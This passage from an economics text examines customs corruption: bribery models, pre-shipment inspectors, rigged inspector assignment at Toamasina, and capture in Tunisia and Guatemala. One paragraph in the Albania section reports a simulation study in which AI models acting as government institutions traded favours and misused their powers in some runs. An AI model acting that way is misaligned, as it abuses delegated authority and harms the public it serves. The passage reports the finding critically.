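If the importer can also bribe the inspector, the two values will match and comparing them will reveal nothing. The only remaining risks are the small ones from the earlier example, in which the importer would pay up to $13,500 and the officer wanted at least $1,000. That leaves up to $12,500 for the inspector. If he has as much to lose as the officer and the same 2 percent chance of getting caught, he too will accept $1,000, so the importer can bribe them both for $2,000.

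The inspection firm itself has much more to lose. If exposure would cost it a contract that brings in $5 million of profit, a 2 percent risk of exposure is an expected loss of $100,000, far more than the importer could offer. The firm's managers have good reason to refuse a bribe on a single container. But the employee who examines the shoes does not receive that profit, and he will refuse only if the firm supervises him closely. In effect, the government is relying on the firm to supervise its inspectors better than the government supervises its own officers, which the firm may or may not do.

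Distance makes three-way collusion harder, because the inspector may work on another continent and never meet the customs officer. But they don't need to meet, since the seller can bribe the inspector while the importer's broker bribes the officer. The government could pay each side for exposing the other, but large rewards would also encourage false accusations, as Polinsky and Shavell showed for enforcers in general.

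### Small shipments and duty-free zones in the Philippines

An importer can also avoid the inspector altogether. Until 1990, inspectors in the Philippines did not examine shipments worth less than $5,000, so an importer could split $100,000 of shoes into 21 consignments and escape inspection. The government then lowered the threshold to $500, so he would need more than 200 consignments.

The tighter rule applied only to goods from some countries, so Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, used imports from the other countries as a comparison group to remove the influence of anything that affected all Philippine imports alike. Importers used small shipments less once inspectors began to check them. But many instead avoided duty by sending goods through export processing zones, where manufacturers can import materials duty-free if they export what they make. Yang could not rule out that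 total duty avoidance had stayed the same.

Displacement was greater for products with high tariffs and large import volumes. The abstract of *Can Enforcement Backfire?* attributes this to the fixed cost of changing methods. Suppose it costs $40,000 to set up a company in a zone and find cooperative staff. An importer who saves $15,000 a container would recover the cost on his third container, while one who brings in a single container a year would probably just pay the duty. Closing a loophole can therefore deter small evaders and leave the largest ones almost unaffected.

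This can be true even though Anson and colleagues found that inspection reduced undervaluation in the Philippines, because a false invoice and a false claim to duty-free treatment are different frauds. An importer who moves his shoes into a processing zone no longer needs to understate their price.

Displacement was much smaller after Mozambique's tariff cut, probably because importers there had no duty left to avoid on the affected goods. Philippine importers still owed the duty, so they had as much reason as before to look for ways to avoid it.

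Yang's two studies are also compatible. Between 1989 and 1992, the Philippine programme covered less than half of imports, whereas most other programmes cover far more and are harder to avoid. In March 1992 the government extended inspection to essentially all imports. A government that inspects only some shipments should expect evasion to shift to the rest, especially where duties are high.

### Who hires the inspector

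Yang suggests that hiring private inspectors may make sense if competition gives them a strong incentive to stay honest. But the market was not very competitive in the late 1990s. By Rome's count, five firms offered the service, and SGS worked for 28 of the 34 countries that used it, 18 of them as the only provider. SGS had a reputation to protect, since a scandal in one country could endanger its contracts in the other 27, but a government that wanted to dismiss it had few alternatives.

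The firm has little reason to care what happens to its reports, because it receives about 1 percent of the value of the shoes whether or not the government recovers the missing duty. It may also have reason not to make customs too competent, because a government with a good customs service would no longer need it. Mikuriya (2009), in *The Evolution of Customs Valuation in the Developing World*, studied inspection programmes in the Philippines, Kenya, Bangladesh and Togo. He found little evidence that the firms had passed on skills or technology to customs officers, and concluded that some countries had come to depend on expensive contracts. The only governments that managed to do without the firms were those that made serious efforts to reform customs directly. Mikuriya headed the World Customs Organization, so one might expect him to be sceptical of private competitors to customs services.

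In most countries the government pays the firm, which stops importers from choosing a lenient inspector but also gives a few senior officials control of a valuable contract. If a firm inspects $8 billion of imports a year for a 1 percent fee, it earns $80 million, and a secret commission of 5 percent would be $4 million. That is about 15,000 times the average bribe that Sequeira and Djankov recorded in Maputo. An official who takes such a commission has little reason to report that the firm does its job badly.

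Pakistan is the best-known case of alleged corruption in awarding these contracts. Its inspection programme began in 1990, stopped in late 1991 and resumed in September 1994, according to Yang's records. Prosecutors later alleged that SGS and another Swiss firm, Cotecna, had paid commissions to offshore companies to win the work, and that the money benefited the prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, and her husband, Asif Ali Zardari. Both denied wrongdoing. A Pakistani court convicted them in 1999, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2001 because of judicial bias and ordered a retrial. A Swiss magistrate found them guilty of money laundering in 2003, but they contested it, and the Geneva authorities closed the case in 2008, after Bhutto's death. In 2015 a Pakistani court acquitted Zardari in both the SGS and Cotecna cases.

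The proceedings therefore do not establish that anyone bought the contracts. Such an allegation can be hard to settle, and this one took more than 15 years and courts in two countries. An officer in a dispute over a container of shoes has superiors who can discipline her, but when the suspects run the government, the officials who would normally investigate may owe them their jobs.

An experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence on how to keep a private inspector honest. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and under the usual system they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports that auditors working under this system found 7 percent of factories over the limit for particulate pollution, while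 independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent.

The researchers randomly chose some factories for a new system, in which they assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, they could not determine how much each contributed.

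Most pre-shipment inspection already has one part of the Gujarat reform, since the importer does not pay the inspector. In countries where importers do pay, the government could collect the fee and pay the firm itself. Repeating some of the inspections, as Gujarat did with chimney measurements, would be harder because two honest inspectors may disagree about the price of the same shoes. The method would work better for quantities, because customs can weigh or count the goods again on arrival and compare the result with the firm's report.

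### The limits set by the WTO

Exporters objected to pre-shipment inspection long before the WTO restricted it. In 1986 four trade groups in Florida filed a complaint with the US government about its use in Latin America and the Caribbean. The resulting Agreement on Preshipment Inspection, part of the 1994 treaties that established the WTO, allowed the practice but, as Rome describes it, required governments to apply it without discrimination, publish their procedures and keep sellers' information confidential. The agreement also set up a separate process for resolving disputes. It did not commit governments to eventually inspecting goods themselves again.

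The WTO's rules on customs valuation did more to weaken the inspectors' reports. Mikuriya explains that after about 2000, as developing countries began to apply these rules, customs could no longer use the firm's price as the taxable value and could use it only to test whether the importer's declared price was believable. In the shoe example, a report that the shoes are worth $20 a pair now only gives the officer grounds to question the declared $12.

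This returns to the officer much of the discretion that the government had paid the firm to remove. It also makes the reports less useful for catching corrupt officers. When a superior finds a gap between the firm's value and the declared value, the officer can say she followed the rules and accepted the importer's explanation.

Governments gradually gave up the traditional service. Mikuriya cites figures from the inspection industry's association, which counted 41 traditional contracts in 2001 and 14 in 2008. By then, another 17 customs services were paying firms to inspect only selected shipments, or to help customs inspect goods on arrival. GasyNet provides similar help with its risk scores at Toamasina.

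The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, bars members from requiring pre-shipment inspection to establish the value or tariff classification of goods, although developing countries could delay applying the rule. The agreement discourages new requirements for other kinds of pre-shipment inspection but does not forbid them, so a government can still have goods checked abroad for quality or safety. A government that wants to check the declared value of goods must now generally do so after they arrive, through its own customs service or a contractor working alongside it.

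## Random assignment and software as a check on officials

If customs officers must judge the value of goods themselves, a government can still prevent brokers from choosing their inspector by assigning officers at random. A broker who knows that a corrupt inspector will handle his container can agree on a bribe before he files the declaration. Under random assignment, he has to file before he knows who the inspector is, and the inspector may be honest.

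How well this deters him depends on how many inspectors are corrupt. Suppose he declares the $100,000 container of shoes at half its value, which saves $15,000, and that a corrupt inspector charges $1,050 to accept it. With her he gains $13,950. Honest inspectors catch four in five such declarations and add a $15,000 fine to the missing duty, so with them he loses $9,000 on average. If a share s of inspectors is corrupt, the false declaration pays when

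13,950s > 9,000(1 − s)

which means when s is above 39 percent. With four corrupt inspectors out of 16 he would lose about $3,300 a container on average, and with eight he would gain about $2,500. A broker who can choose his inspector needs only one. But if honest inspectors caught just half of the false values, he would break even with them and profit whenever he drew a corrupt one, so random assignment is a weak defence against frauds that honest inspectors often miss.

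Random assignment also does not stop a broker from offering a bribe once he knows which officer has his papers. In Maputo, brokers and officers met more or less by chance, and brokers still paid bribes on over half of shipments. It does not protect an honest importer from extortion either, since whichever inspector he is assigned can hold up his container.

### Pairs that meet too often

Chalendard and colleagues (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2023) tested whether customs in Toamasina assigned inspectors by the rules. The software kept no record of who was logged in when, so they could not check each assignment directly. Instead, they looked for brokers who got the same inspector more often than the rules would produce.

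Fast inspectors receive more files than slow ones, but an inspector who handles 8 percent of all declarations in a half-year should also handle about 8 percent of each broker's. The excess share of a pair is therefore

E = x/n − p

where n is the number of declarations the broker filed, x the number of these that the inspector handled, and p her share of all declarations at the port.

A hypothetical broker files 173 declarations in six months, the average at Toamasina, at a port with 16 equally available inspectors. Under random assignment, each inspector should handle 6.25 percent of them, or 10.8 declarations. A given inspector would receive 20 or more by chance only about 0.6 percent of the time. If one inspector has 28, her share is 16.2 percent, about 10 percentage points more than expected.

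The actual test was stricter, because nobody knew exactly what share each inspector should have had. Chalendard and colleagues drew 1,000 plausible sets of shares and simulated 10,000 random assignments for each. They flagged an inspector-broker pair only if its real number of declarations exceeded the number in 99 percent of the simulations in at least 99 percent of the sets. Flagged pairs accounted for 10.3 percent of the 45,058 declarations in their sample from January 2015 to November 2017. In an average half-year, they flagged 23 of 690 possible pairs, involving 10 of the 16 inspectors and 14 of the 45 brokers. Testing 690 pairs at the 1 percent level would flag about seven by chance, so a few of the 23 may be innocent, but chance can't explain most of them.

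The 10 percent includes declarations that were not manipulated. All 28 of the invented inspector's declarations would count as deviant, although about 11 would have reached her anyway. The test also misses every bribe that a broker agreed with a randomly assigned inspector. If a manager had set one bribe price for all inspectors, brokers would have had no reason to choose among them, and the researchers would have found nothing.

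The researchers also examined two groups of declarations outside the main sample, where the inspector's decision was not worth money. They found no excess pairings of brokers and inspectors among goods that owed no tax, and 1 percent among goods from trusted traders, which nobody inspects. This suggests that the excess pairings in the main sample were deliberate.

Most of the deviation was already present in the software's first assignments, which suggests that the staff who ran the software were responsible. The port manager's later reassignments made it worse. An outside auditor noticed that staff were using an administrator account several times a day, when they should have needed it only a few times a year. The auditor also noticed people queuing outside the office of the head of IT, who normally has no reason to see clients. When the researchers showed the port manager their first results,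 he acknowledged that manipulation was common.

### Riskier goods and gentler inspections

Excess pairings would cost the state nothing if the goods were ordinary and the inspectors strict, so the researchers checked how risky the deviant declarations were before inspection and how inspectors then treated them.

| For each extra 10 percentage points of excess share | Difference |
|---|---|
| **Before inspection** | |
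| Risk score, on a scale of 1 to 9 | 0.5 points higher |
| Tax rate | 3.1 percentage points higher |
| Declared price, relative to the median for similar goods | About 6% lower |
| **During inspection** | |
| Clearance time | About 20% shorter, or four hours |
| Chance that the inspector records fraud (average 8%) | 2.8 percentage points lower |
| Upward correction of the tax due (average 2%) | 0.9 percentage points lower |
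| Estimated tax loss | 3.9% higher |

The differences before inspection are simple correlations. Chalendard and colleagues adjusted the differences during inspection for risk, product, origin and month, and for each inspector's usual strictness and each broker's usual compliance. An inspector was therefore more lenient with the brokers she met too often than with others, on goods that deserved closer scrutiny.

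Importers who used several brokers tended to give their riskiest shipments to the brokers with the most excess pairings. The importers may have known about the scheme, or these brokers may have offered them a better price.

### What the scheme cost

Deviant declarations brought in an average of $11,423 each in tax. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that they would have yielded another $2,962 each, or 26 percent more, if inspectors had treated them like other declarations. By that estimate, the state collected about 21 percent less tax on them than it should have, and total tax revenue in the sample would have been about 3 percent higher without the scheme.

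These estimates depend heavily on how one measures the missing tax. The 3.9 percent in the table comes from comparing declared prices with the median that Malagasy importers reported. By rough calculation, it implies a loss of only about 4 percent on deviant declarations and 0.5 percent of total revenue. To estimate the scheme's cost, the researchers instead used exporting countries' prices, corrected for hidden weight, and dropped the controls for individual inspectors and brokers. On that basis, an extra 10 points of excess share goes with a 21 percent loss. The change is well justified, since a median drawn from undervalued declarations is itself too low, but the scheme's true cost could be well under 3 percent. Customs fraud at the port presumably costs more in total, because the estimate leaves out deals between brokers and inspectors who met by chance.

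In a typical half-year, two inspectors (not always the same two) accounted for 55 percent of the loss, and five brokers accounted for over 70 percent.

Managers would have missed these inspectors because their tax yield per declaration was high. Half of all deviant declarations could have yielded over $20,000 in tax, compared with a quarter of the others. Suppose an honest inspector gets containers that owe $30,000 a quarter of the time and containers that owe $5,000 the rest of the time. She collects all the tax owed, an average of $11,250 per container. A corrupt colleague arranges to get the $30,000 containers half the time and forgives $9,000 on each. She still averages $13,000, so a customs service that rewards revenue would give her the bonus. Her corruption shows up only when similar consignments are compared. In the actual data, inspectors with more excess pairings collected substantially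 less on high-value declarations.

### Innocent explanations

The evidence for corruption in the study is a pattern in the data and what auditors and inspectors told the researchers. Nobody in the study observed a bribe, so the case is weaker if something harmless could produce the same pattern.

The results barely changed when the researchers controlled for how many declarations an inspector and a broker had handled together in the previous six months. This suggests that inspectors weren't going easy on brokers simply because they knew from experience that they were reliable. Familiarity also can't explain why the goods were riskier before the inspector saw them. The results were almost the same after controlling for the inspector's monthly workload, since absent colleagues could leave her with more of everyone's files and less time to check them, and after excluding declarations filed at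 night or at weekends.

IT staff may also have steered goods towards inspectors who were honest but bad at checking them, which is harder to dismiss. When the researchers compared how the same inspector treated the same product, deviant goods still had lower declared prices and smaller price corrections, but the difference in tax losses was no longer statistically significant. If so, some inspectors would be innocent, but there would still be corruption, since somebody would have had to persuade the IT staff.

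The relationship that mattered might also have been between the inspector and the importer, with the broker only handling the paperwork. Chalendard and colleagues tested this on importers with at least 50 declarations in a half-year and describe the broker effect as robustly significant, which overstates their results. Clearance was still clearly faster, but the effects on recorded fraud and tax corrections were only marginally significant, and those on value corrections and tax losses were not significant. This may be because the sample was less than a quarter of its original size.

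### When a contractor took over assignment

After seeing an early version of the study, the head of customs punished several inspectors, suspended the head of IT, and handed the assignment of inspectors to GasyNet, the contractor that already supplied the risk scores. From 18 November 2017, GasyNet's own software drew inspectors at random, and excess pairings almost vanished. If work schedules or absences had been the main cause, the pairings should have continued. (Some did appear by chance a few months later, when several inspectors went on strike.)

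About four months after the change, some inspectors and brokers were again being paired more often than chance would predict. Customs' records showed more declarations cleared than GasyNet had assigned, because customs IT staff had found a way to keep some out of the new system. Over the year they withheld 1,275 declarations, or 7.2 percent of the total. Many probably belonged to brokers with no part in the scheme, but withheld declarations went disproportionately to inspectors who had been paired with the same brokers unusually often before the reform. The withheld declarations had tax rates almost 9 percentage points higher than the others, and their declared prices were about 20 percent lower relative to the median.

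This let Chalendard and colleagues compare declarations that GasyNet had assigned at random with those that staff had withheld from the draw. When GasyNet picked the inspector, she gave no special treatment to brokers she happened to meet often. When staff had withheld the declaration and it reached an inspector who met the broker more often than chance would predict, she cleared it faster, recorded less fraud and made smaller corrections. An innocent explanation would have to account for why leniency depended on whether a declaration had bypassed the random draw.

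The reform brought little lasting revenue. Tax per declaration rose in the first few months and then fell back. The new manipulation scheme cost an estimated 2.6 percent of revenue, almost as much as the old one, though it involved far fewer declarations. The declarations that staff withheld and that ended up in excess pairings would have yielded more than twice as much tax if inspectors had treated them normally. Those with the most to gain seem to have found another route, as Philippine importers did when they moved to duty-free zones. Customs eventually ended the manipulation with better IT systems.

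The second scheme was easier to find than the first because two organisations kept separate lists. If customs had run the draw itself, the same staff would have controlled both the assignments and the only record of them. However, GasyNet could expose only declarations that had bypassed its system. If a broker waited for the draw and then bribed the officer assigned his papers, the two lists would still match.

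### Risk scores and who acts on them

GasyNet's risk scores seem to have picked out dubious declarations fairly well, since a high score was one of the best predictors that a declaration would be in an excess pairing. The contractor had identified many of the suspicious consignments, but inspectors let them through.

The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* describes a randomised trial in Madagascar in which inspectors received detailed comments on what might be wrong with some high-risk declarations. Inspectors reported more fraud on these declarations, but tax revenue changed little, and it changed least on those that should have yielded the most. Inspectors may have used the comments to report minor frauds while continuing to overlook the lucrative ones.

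AI could make risk scores more accurate, which would help an honest inspector who cannot tell whether $12 is a fair price for a pair of shoes, but a corrupt inspector who has agreed to accept that price already knows it is false. A better score would constrain her only if somebody else received it and asked why she had cleared a high-risk container in an hour without corrections.

### Computerised imports in Colombia

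Colombia's experience with customs software looks more encouraging. The country computerised import transactions at its 26 customs offices one after another between 2000 and 2005, so *Corruption, Custom Reform and Firm Growth* (Laajaj, Eslava and Kinda, 2017) could compare computerised offices with those still waiting. The reform reduced direct contact between firms and customs agents, which gave agents fewer opportunities to demand money.

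Declared imports and tax collections rose at the reformed ports. *The Costs of Bureaucracy and Corruption at Customs* (Laajaj, Eslava and Kinda, 2022) attributes almost 40 percent of the increase in imports to less under-reporting. The rest came from firms importing more and from importers switching to reformed ports. Clearance times became more predictable. Sales grew by 5.2 percent at manufacturing firms that imported and fell by 3.9 percent at non-importing firms in the same municipalities.

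The fall in customs corruption prosecutions after the reform could mean either that officials took fewer bribes or that prosecutors found it harder to catch them. Estimates of the reform's effect on total trade are also too high, because some importers switched ports, which raised imports at the reformed ports and lowered them at the others. An importer who relied on bribes to evade duty had reason to avoid a reformed port, so those who switched to one were probably escaping delays or extortion, as South African firms did when they avoided Maputo. The decline in under-reporting suggests that collusive bribery fell as well.

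Toamasina had electronic filing throughout the period that Chalendard and colleagues studied, so the findings there show how insiders can profit from existing software. Colombia's results measure what a country can gain by replacing face-to-face dealings with software. The effects on Colombian firms grew over time, so the benefits there do not seem to have faded within months, as the extra revenue did in Madagascar.

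### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping citizens use the state's online services, and announced that it would take a role in public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) summarises his argument that AI would reduce corruption and nepotism by limiting human discretion over tenders. A customs service could make the same argument for software that values imported shoes.

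Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. According to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, they allege that officials there took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. The agency's director general and her deputy have been under house arrest since December 2025. Prosecutors had not formally charged either of them by January, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026), but the later El País article describes the director general as charged. Nothing so far indicates that anyone used Diella itself to break the law.

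The case also doesn't test whether software can clean up procurement. Almost a year after Diella's appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been written. The allegations do illustrate that a bidder would want to bribe Diella's builders if it ever judged tenders. Holod cites a legal scholar at King's College London who asks whether they could have tuned it to let dubious contracts through. At Toamasina, the people who ran the software appear to have done something similar by letting brokers pay for the inspector they wanted.

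An AI system might also break rules without anyone tampering with it. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave AI models the roles of government institutions in simulations that divided authority in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed abuses such as trading favours or misusing its powers in none of the runs under one set of rules and in 60 percent under another. Judging by the percentages, each setting had only about ten runs, and another AI model judged what counted as corruption, so the exact rates are unreliable. The differences between settings still suggest that an AI official would need supervision too.

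The threat of dismissal cannot deter software, so any penalty has to fall on people. Kayser-Bril reports in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a September 2025 decree makes Rama responsible for establishing Diella and for how it functions. But the government never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's individual decisions, according to El País, and the opposition has asked the Constitutional Court to rule on who is.

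## When the customs service itself is captured

Higher pay, outside inspectors and random assignment all depend on senior officials who want to catch corruption. If people who evade duty control those officials, the officials won't support honest inspectors and are unlikely to punish dishonest ones. Economists call it capture when the people a customs service should police control its appointments, rules or systems and no longer need to buy its decisions one by one.

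### How capture differs from frequent bribery

Capture differs from ordinary bribery in that an importer's favoured treatment survives the replacement of the officer at the desk. The new officer continues it because her superiors expect it or because she is afraid. Bribery was common in Maputo, but when an officer moved to another post, a broker had to make a new deal with her successor, who might have refused. Toamasina was somewhere in between. If a broker lost one cooperative inspector, staff who manipulated the software could send his files to another, but they could not make an honest inspector lenient.

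Rulers can capture a customs service by appointing its head, firms can do so by paying senior officials or politicians, and criminal groups can do so by threatening whoever holds a useful post. These categories overlap, since a ruler may own firms. A firm with enough influence may not have to break the law at the border. *Political Connections and Tariff Evasion*, by Rijkers, Baghdadi and Raballand, cites earlier studies in which politically connected firms obtained exclusive import licences.

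Capture changes what an officer risks. In the earlier example, an officer with a job rent of $50,000 and a 2 percent chance of dismissal would accept no bribe below $1,000. Suppose that she could also lose her job for refusing to help. Leaving aside prison and other punishments,

Officer's minimum = (d − h)J

where d is the chance of dismissal for helping, h the chance of dismissal for refusing, and J her job rent. If h is 10 percent, her minimum is −$4,000, so she would let the goods through for nothing. Doubling her job rent would lower the minimum to −$8,000, because she would have more to lose by refusing. Higher pay therefore backfires when superiors are more likely to dismiss an officer for honesty than for corruption.

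Capturing a service costs a lot, so it suits people who evade duty on a large scale. An importer who declares the $100,000 container of shoes at half its value pays a bribe of about $1,050 and can expect to lose another $1,500 in penalties. If paying the head of customs $500,000 a year would spare him both costs, it becomes worthwhile at about 200 containers a year. Small importers could afford the same protection only if someone collected their payments and passed part of the money up.

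### The Ben Ali family's firms in Tunisia

Zine El Abidine Ben Ali ruled Tunisia from 1987 until a revolution overthrew him in January 2011. The new authorities confiscated the businesses of 114 people, including Ben Ali, his relatives and his in-laws, which gave researchers an unusually reliable list of firms with political connections. Rijkers and colleagues matched 662 of these firms with customs records for 2000 to 2009 and found that 206 of them imported goods. These 206 made up 0.7 percent of importing firms but 2.3 percent of imports.

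The researchers then compared the export records of Tunisia's main trading partners with its own import records. The table converts their averages into dollars. Each row covers products for which one type of firm accounted for more than half of recorded imports.

| Main importers of the product | Recorded exports per $100 of recorded imports, tariff of 36% or more | The same, lower tariffs |
|---|---|---|
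| Ben Ali family firms | $222 | $90 |
| Other private firms selling mainly in Tunisia | $110 | $87 |
| Private firms producing mainly for export | $109 | $103 |
| State-owned firms | $90 | $75 |

A figure slightly below $100 is normal, because import values include freight and insurance and export values usually do not. The family's goods looked ordinary when tariffs were low, but when tariffs were high, more than half of their export value seems to be missing from Tunisia's import records. Poor record-keeping would have affected both columns.

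Most of the difference between the family's firms and others came from prices. For the high-tariff goods that the family's firms dominated, prices in trading partners' records were about 59 percent higher than in Tunisian records, compared with 7 percent for goods dominated by other private firms selling in Tunisia. The family's firms did not reliably understate quantities more than others. Tunisia had a policy of scanning every container, and a scanner can reveal undeclared boxes of shoes but not a false price.

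Rijkers and colleagues compared firms in the same industry that imported the same product from the same country in the same year. Family firms declared prices about 8 percent below average on goods with high Tunisian tariffs and no lower than average on the rest. If they had simply bargained better with foreign sellers, they would probably have declared lower prices on the other goods too.

The researchers also followed five state-owned firms that the family acquired. The prices these firms declared fell by about 18 percent, while firms sold to other buyers showed no change. This result is fragile, since it was statistically significant under only one of two ways of calculating the margin of error. It became larger and more reliable when the researchers excluded a firm that made heavy use of duty exemptions, but that left only four firms.

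Customs officials told the researchers that their colleagues were less likely to report fraud by the family's firms, partly because they feared retaliation and damage to their careers. The firms also seemed to know how customs chose which shipments to check, and adapted when it introduced new controls. Nobody in the study observed a bribe, and the family may not have needed to pay any.

The ruling family's firms faced tariffs no lower than anyone else's, although the family could presumably have lowered the rates on its own goods instead. Rijkers and colleagues suggest that high tariffs may have suited the family because its competitors had to pay them. International trade agreements may also have limited its influence over the rates.

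Rijkers and colleagues estimated the cost by comparing each price that a family firm declared with the median price that other private firms declared for the same product, then multiplying the gap by the quantity and the tariff. They estimated that the family's firms evaded $1.2 billion more between 2002 and 2009 than other private firms would have, including $217 million in 2009 alone. They call the estimate very conservative because it leaves out underreported quantities and smuggling.

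The estimate of $217 million in evaded duty is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper's data. Tunisia imported about $19 billion of goods in 2009, so the family firms' 2.3 percent share would be roughly $440 million. To evade $217 million at a 40 percent tariff, the firms would have had to hide more than $540 million, over half the true value of their imports. Their average prices were not nearly that far below other firms' prices, so a few huge or badly mispriced shipments probably account for most of the total. Using the mean price instead of the median raises the estimate to $2.6 billion, which also suggests that extreme values matter. The evidence that the firms evaded duty is much stronger than the evidence for the amount.

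After the revolution, the ratio of trading partners' prices to Tunisian prices fell by about a third on the high-tariff goods that the family had dominated, compared with about 3 percent on other high-tariff goods. One would expect this if the family's power, rather than deals with particular officers, had kept declared prices low.

But other people kept evading duty. On goods the family had not dominated, the gap between recorded exports and imports widened by 5.7 percent, mainly because of missing quantities. Rijkers and colleagues link this to a rise in informal trade with Libya and Algeria, and conclude that tariff evasion in Tunisia increased after the revolution.

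### La Línea in Guatemala

In Guatemala, a court found that the president and vice-president took a share of the bribes that firms paid. Prosecutors built the case with the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG), a UN-backed body of outside investigators. According to an official presentation of the case hosted by RICIG (2020), the investigators began in May 2014 with a group of importers they suspected of smuggling. They found that these importers were dealing with a network of brokers who helped them pay less tax. In April 2015 the investigators announced that they had uncovered an organisation called La Línea, "the line".

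InSight Crime's *Guatemala La Linea customs scandal explained* puts the network at 64 people or more, including at least 28 officials of the tax agency, which also ran customs. Only a few go-betweens connected the officials with the importers, lawyers and others outside the agency, and this separation protected everyone else. Investigators' list of insiders ranged from container inspectors to the head of the agency and included its human resources director and union leader. If the investigators were right, the network could influence who worked at which desk, and replacing one inspector would have made little difference.

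In December 2022 a court sentenced former president Otto Pérez Molina and his vice-president, Roxana Baldetti, to 16 years in prison. They received eight years for illicit association and eight for customs fraud, with fines of over $1 million each (Latin Post, 2022). The court acquitted both of illicit enrichment (Reuters, *Guatemala court sentences ex-President Perez, ex-VP in graft case*, 2022). Pérez Molina denied the charges and said there was no proof.

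An appeals court later upheld the convictions. Centroamérica360's *Confirman en Guatemala sentencias por corrupción contra expresidente y exvicepresidenta* reports that 19 of the 29 defendants were found guilty on the evidence of wiretaps, testimony and financial documents. The judges found that Pérez Molina and Baldetti had benefited from about 61 percent of the bribes, which the article puts at more than $9.4 million. If that figure is the total, the two leaders received about $5.7 million and everyone else shared $3.7 million. An inspector in Maputo who took a bribe presumably kept most of it, whereas most of the money in La Línea went to leaders who did not handle containers themselves but had the power to protect the people who did.

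The court acquitted two former heads of the tax agency for lack of evidence. This weakens the claim that the network controlled the agency's top post, although the network may not have needed that post if it had the president and several senior managers.

Customs fraud in Guatemala also predated this government. IIES-USAC (2015) traces it to the Moreno network, in which soldiers with ties to military intelligence moved from clandestine wartime groups into contraband and tax fraud. Corruption had become established in customs under the secrecy of military rule. La Línea was therefore at least the second such network, and a change of government had not prevented it.

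The investigators did not stay in place for long either. El País' *La Corte de Guatemala anula las órdenes de captura* (2026) reports that President Jimmy Morales declined to renew CICIG's mandate in 2019. Thirteen former prosecutors have since gone into exile, including Juan Francisco Sandoval, who led the investigations against Baldetti. In April 2026 the Supreme Court annulled arrest warrants for CICIG's former head in a different case. Infobae's *La ex vicepresidenta de Guatemala, Roxana Baldetti, está fuera de prisión* (2026) reports that Baldetti has been at home on medical leave since October 2025, after serving ten years of sentences that total 31 years in two cases. *La Línea* (Osegueda, 2026) reports that four other people accused in the La Línea case, including a former tax official, went free in August 2026 because a record of telephone calls was no longer available.

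### Bribes and threats in Antwerp and Rotterdam

Drug traffickers need containers to pass through a port without inspection, rather than at a lower customs duty. eucrim's *Criminal Infiltration of EU Ports* summarises an analysis that Europol, the EU's police agency, published in April 2023 with the ports of Antwerp, Rotterdam and Hamburg/Bremerhaven. EU ports handle over 90 million containers a year, and officers physically inspect 2 to 10 percent of them. Europol concluded that corruption plays a key role in letting criminal networks into the ports.

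Maritime Professional, a trade publication, lists shipping and transport company staff, port workers, importers and representatives of national authorities among those whom trafficking networks corrupt. A customs officer is only one possible target, because other people also have information or access that traffickers want. In duty evasion, by contrast, the officer who sets the tax bill is hard to avoid.

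Published figures on bribes are scarce. *Corruption and drug trafficking in European ports*, an analysts' briefing, mentions bribes of hundreds of thousands of euros in the most extreme cases, but extreme cases reveal little about the usual amount. Even these bribes are small compared with the value of the cargo. The average cocaine shipment that authorities seized in EU ports weighed more than 500 kilograms, according to *Seaports* (2025), a report by the EU's drugs agency (EUDA) and a regional office of the World Customs Organization. At an assumed wholesale price of €25,000 a kilogram, 500 kilograms would be worth €12.5 million, so a bribe of €100,000 would be 0.8 percent of the cargo's value. Traffickers can therefore offer port staff more than any government could pay them.

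Traffickers also use threats. Maritime Professional describes both bribery and intimidation, with violence spreading into the surrounding cities. In the formula above, an officer who refuses risks her safety as well as her job, so her minimum bribe can fall below zero even if her superiors are honest and would protect her career. Traffickers can also repeat the threat to her successor.

Calling customs in Antwerp or Rotterdam captured would still be an exaggeration. EUDA infers from the size of the shipments that criminals have significantly infiltrated EU ports, and that port workers and law enforcement officials are probably taking bribes. This is reasonable, because few traffickers would risk half a tonne of cocaine without help at the destination port. But the figures come from seizures, so they also show that many officers are still doing their jobs. Nothing in these reports suggests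 that traffickers choose the head of customs or write its rules.

Better security may even have increased the demand for insiders. According to the analysts' briefing, traffickers got past new preventive measures through almost systematic corruption, so secure port design is not enough. In January 2024 the EU launched the European Ports Alliance, which brings together customs, police and private port companies. Involving the companies makes sense because many of the people traffickers recruit work for them. Assigning inspectors and port staff to tasks at random, and telling them only at the last moment, could also help by giving traffickers less time to find the right person to bribe or threaten.

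### Replacing the service in Indonesia

A government that has lost control of its customs service can remove the whole staff and bring in someone else. In 1985 President Suharto of Indonesia put SGS, a Swiss inspection company, in charge of inspecting and clearing imports. The Indonesian news site VOI reports that he laid off all 13,000 customs employees and later dismissed half of them. SGS then inspected goods abroad, as in the programmes described earlier.

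Many businessmen considered the change one of Suharto's most important economic reforms, according to a press report reposted by APSN (1997), which also says that it increased revenue from import duties. The Jakarta Post's *Final warning to customs office* (2025) adds that trade procedures became simpler and logistics cheaper, and calls the increase in revenue significant, but neither article gives a figure. Anson and colleagues found no fall in undervaluation in Indonesia, so any extra revenue probably came from better control of quantities and classification, or from growth in trade.

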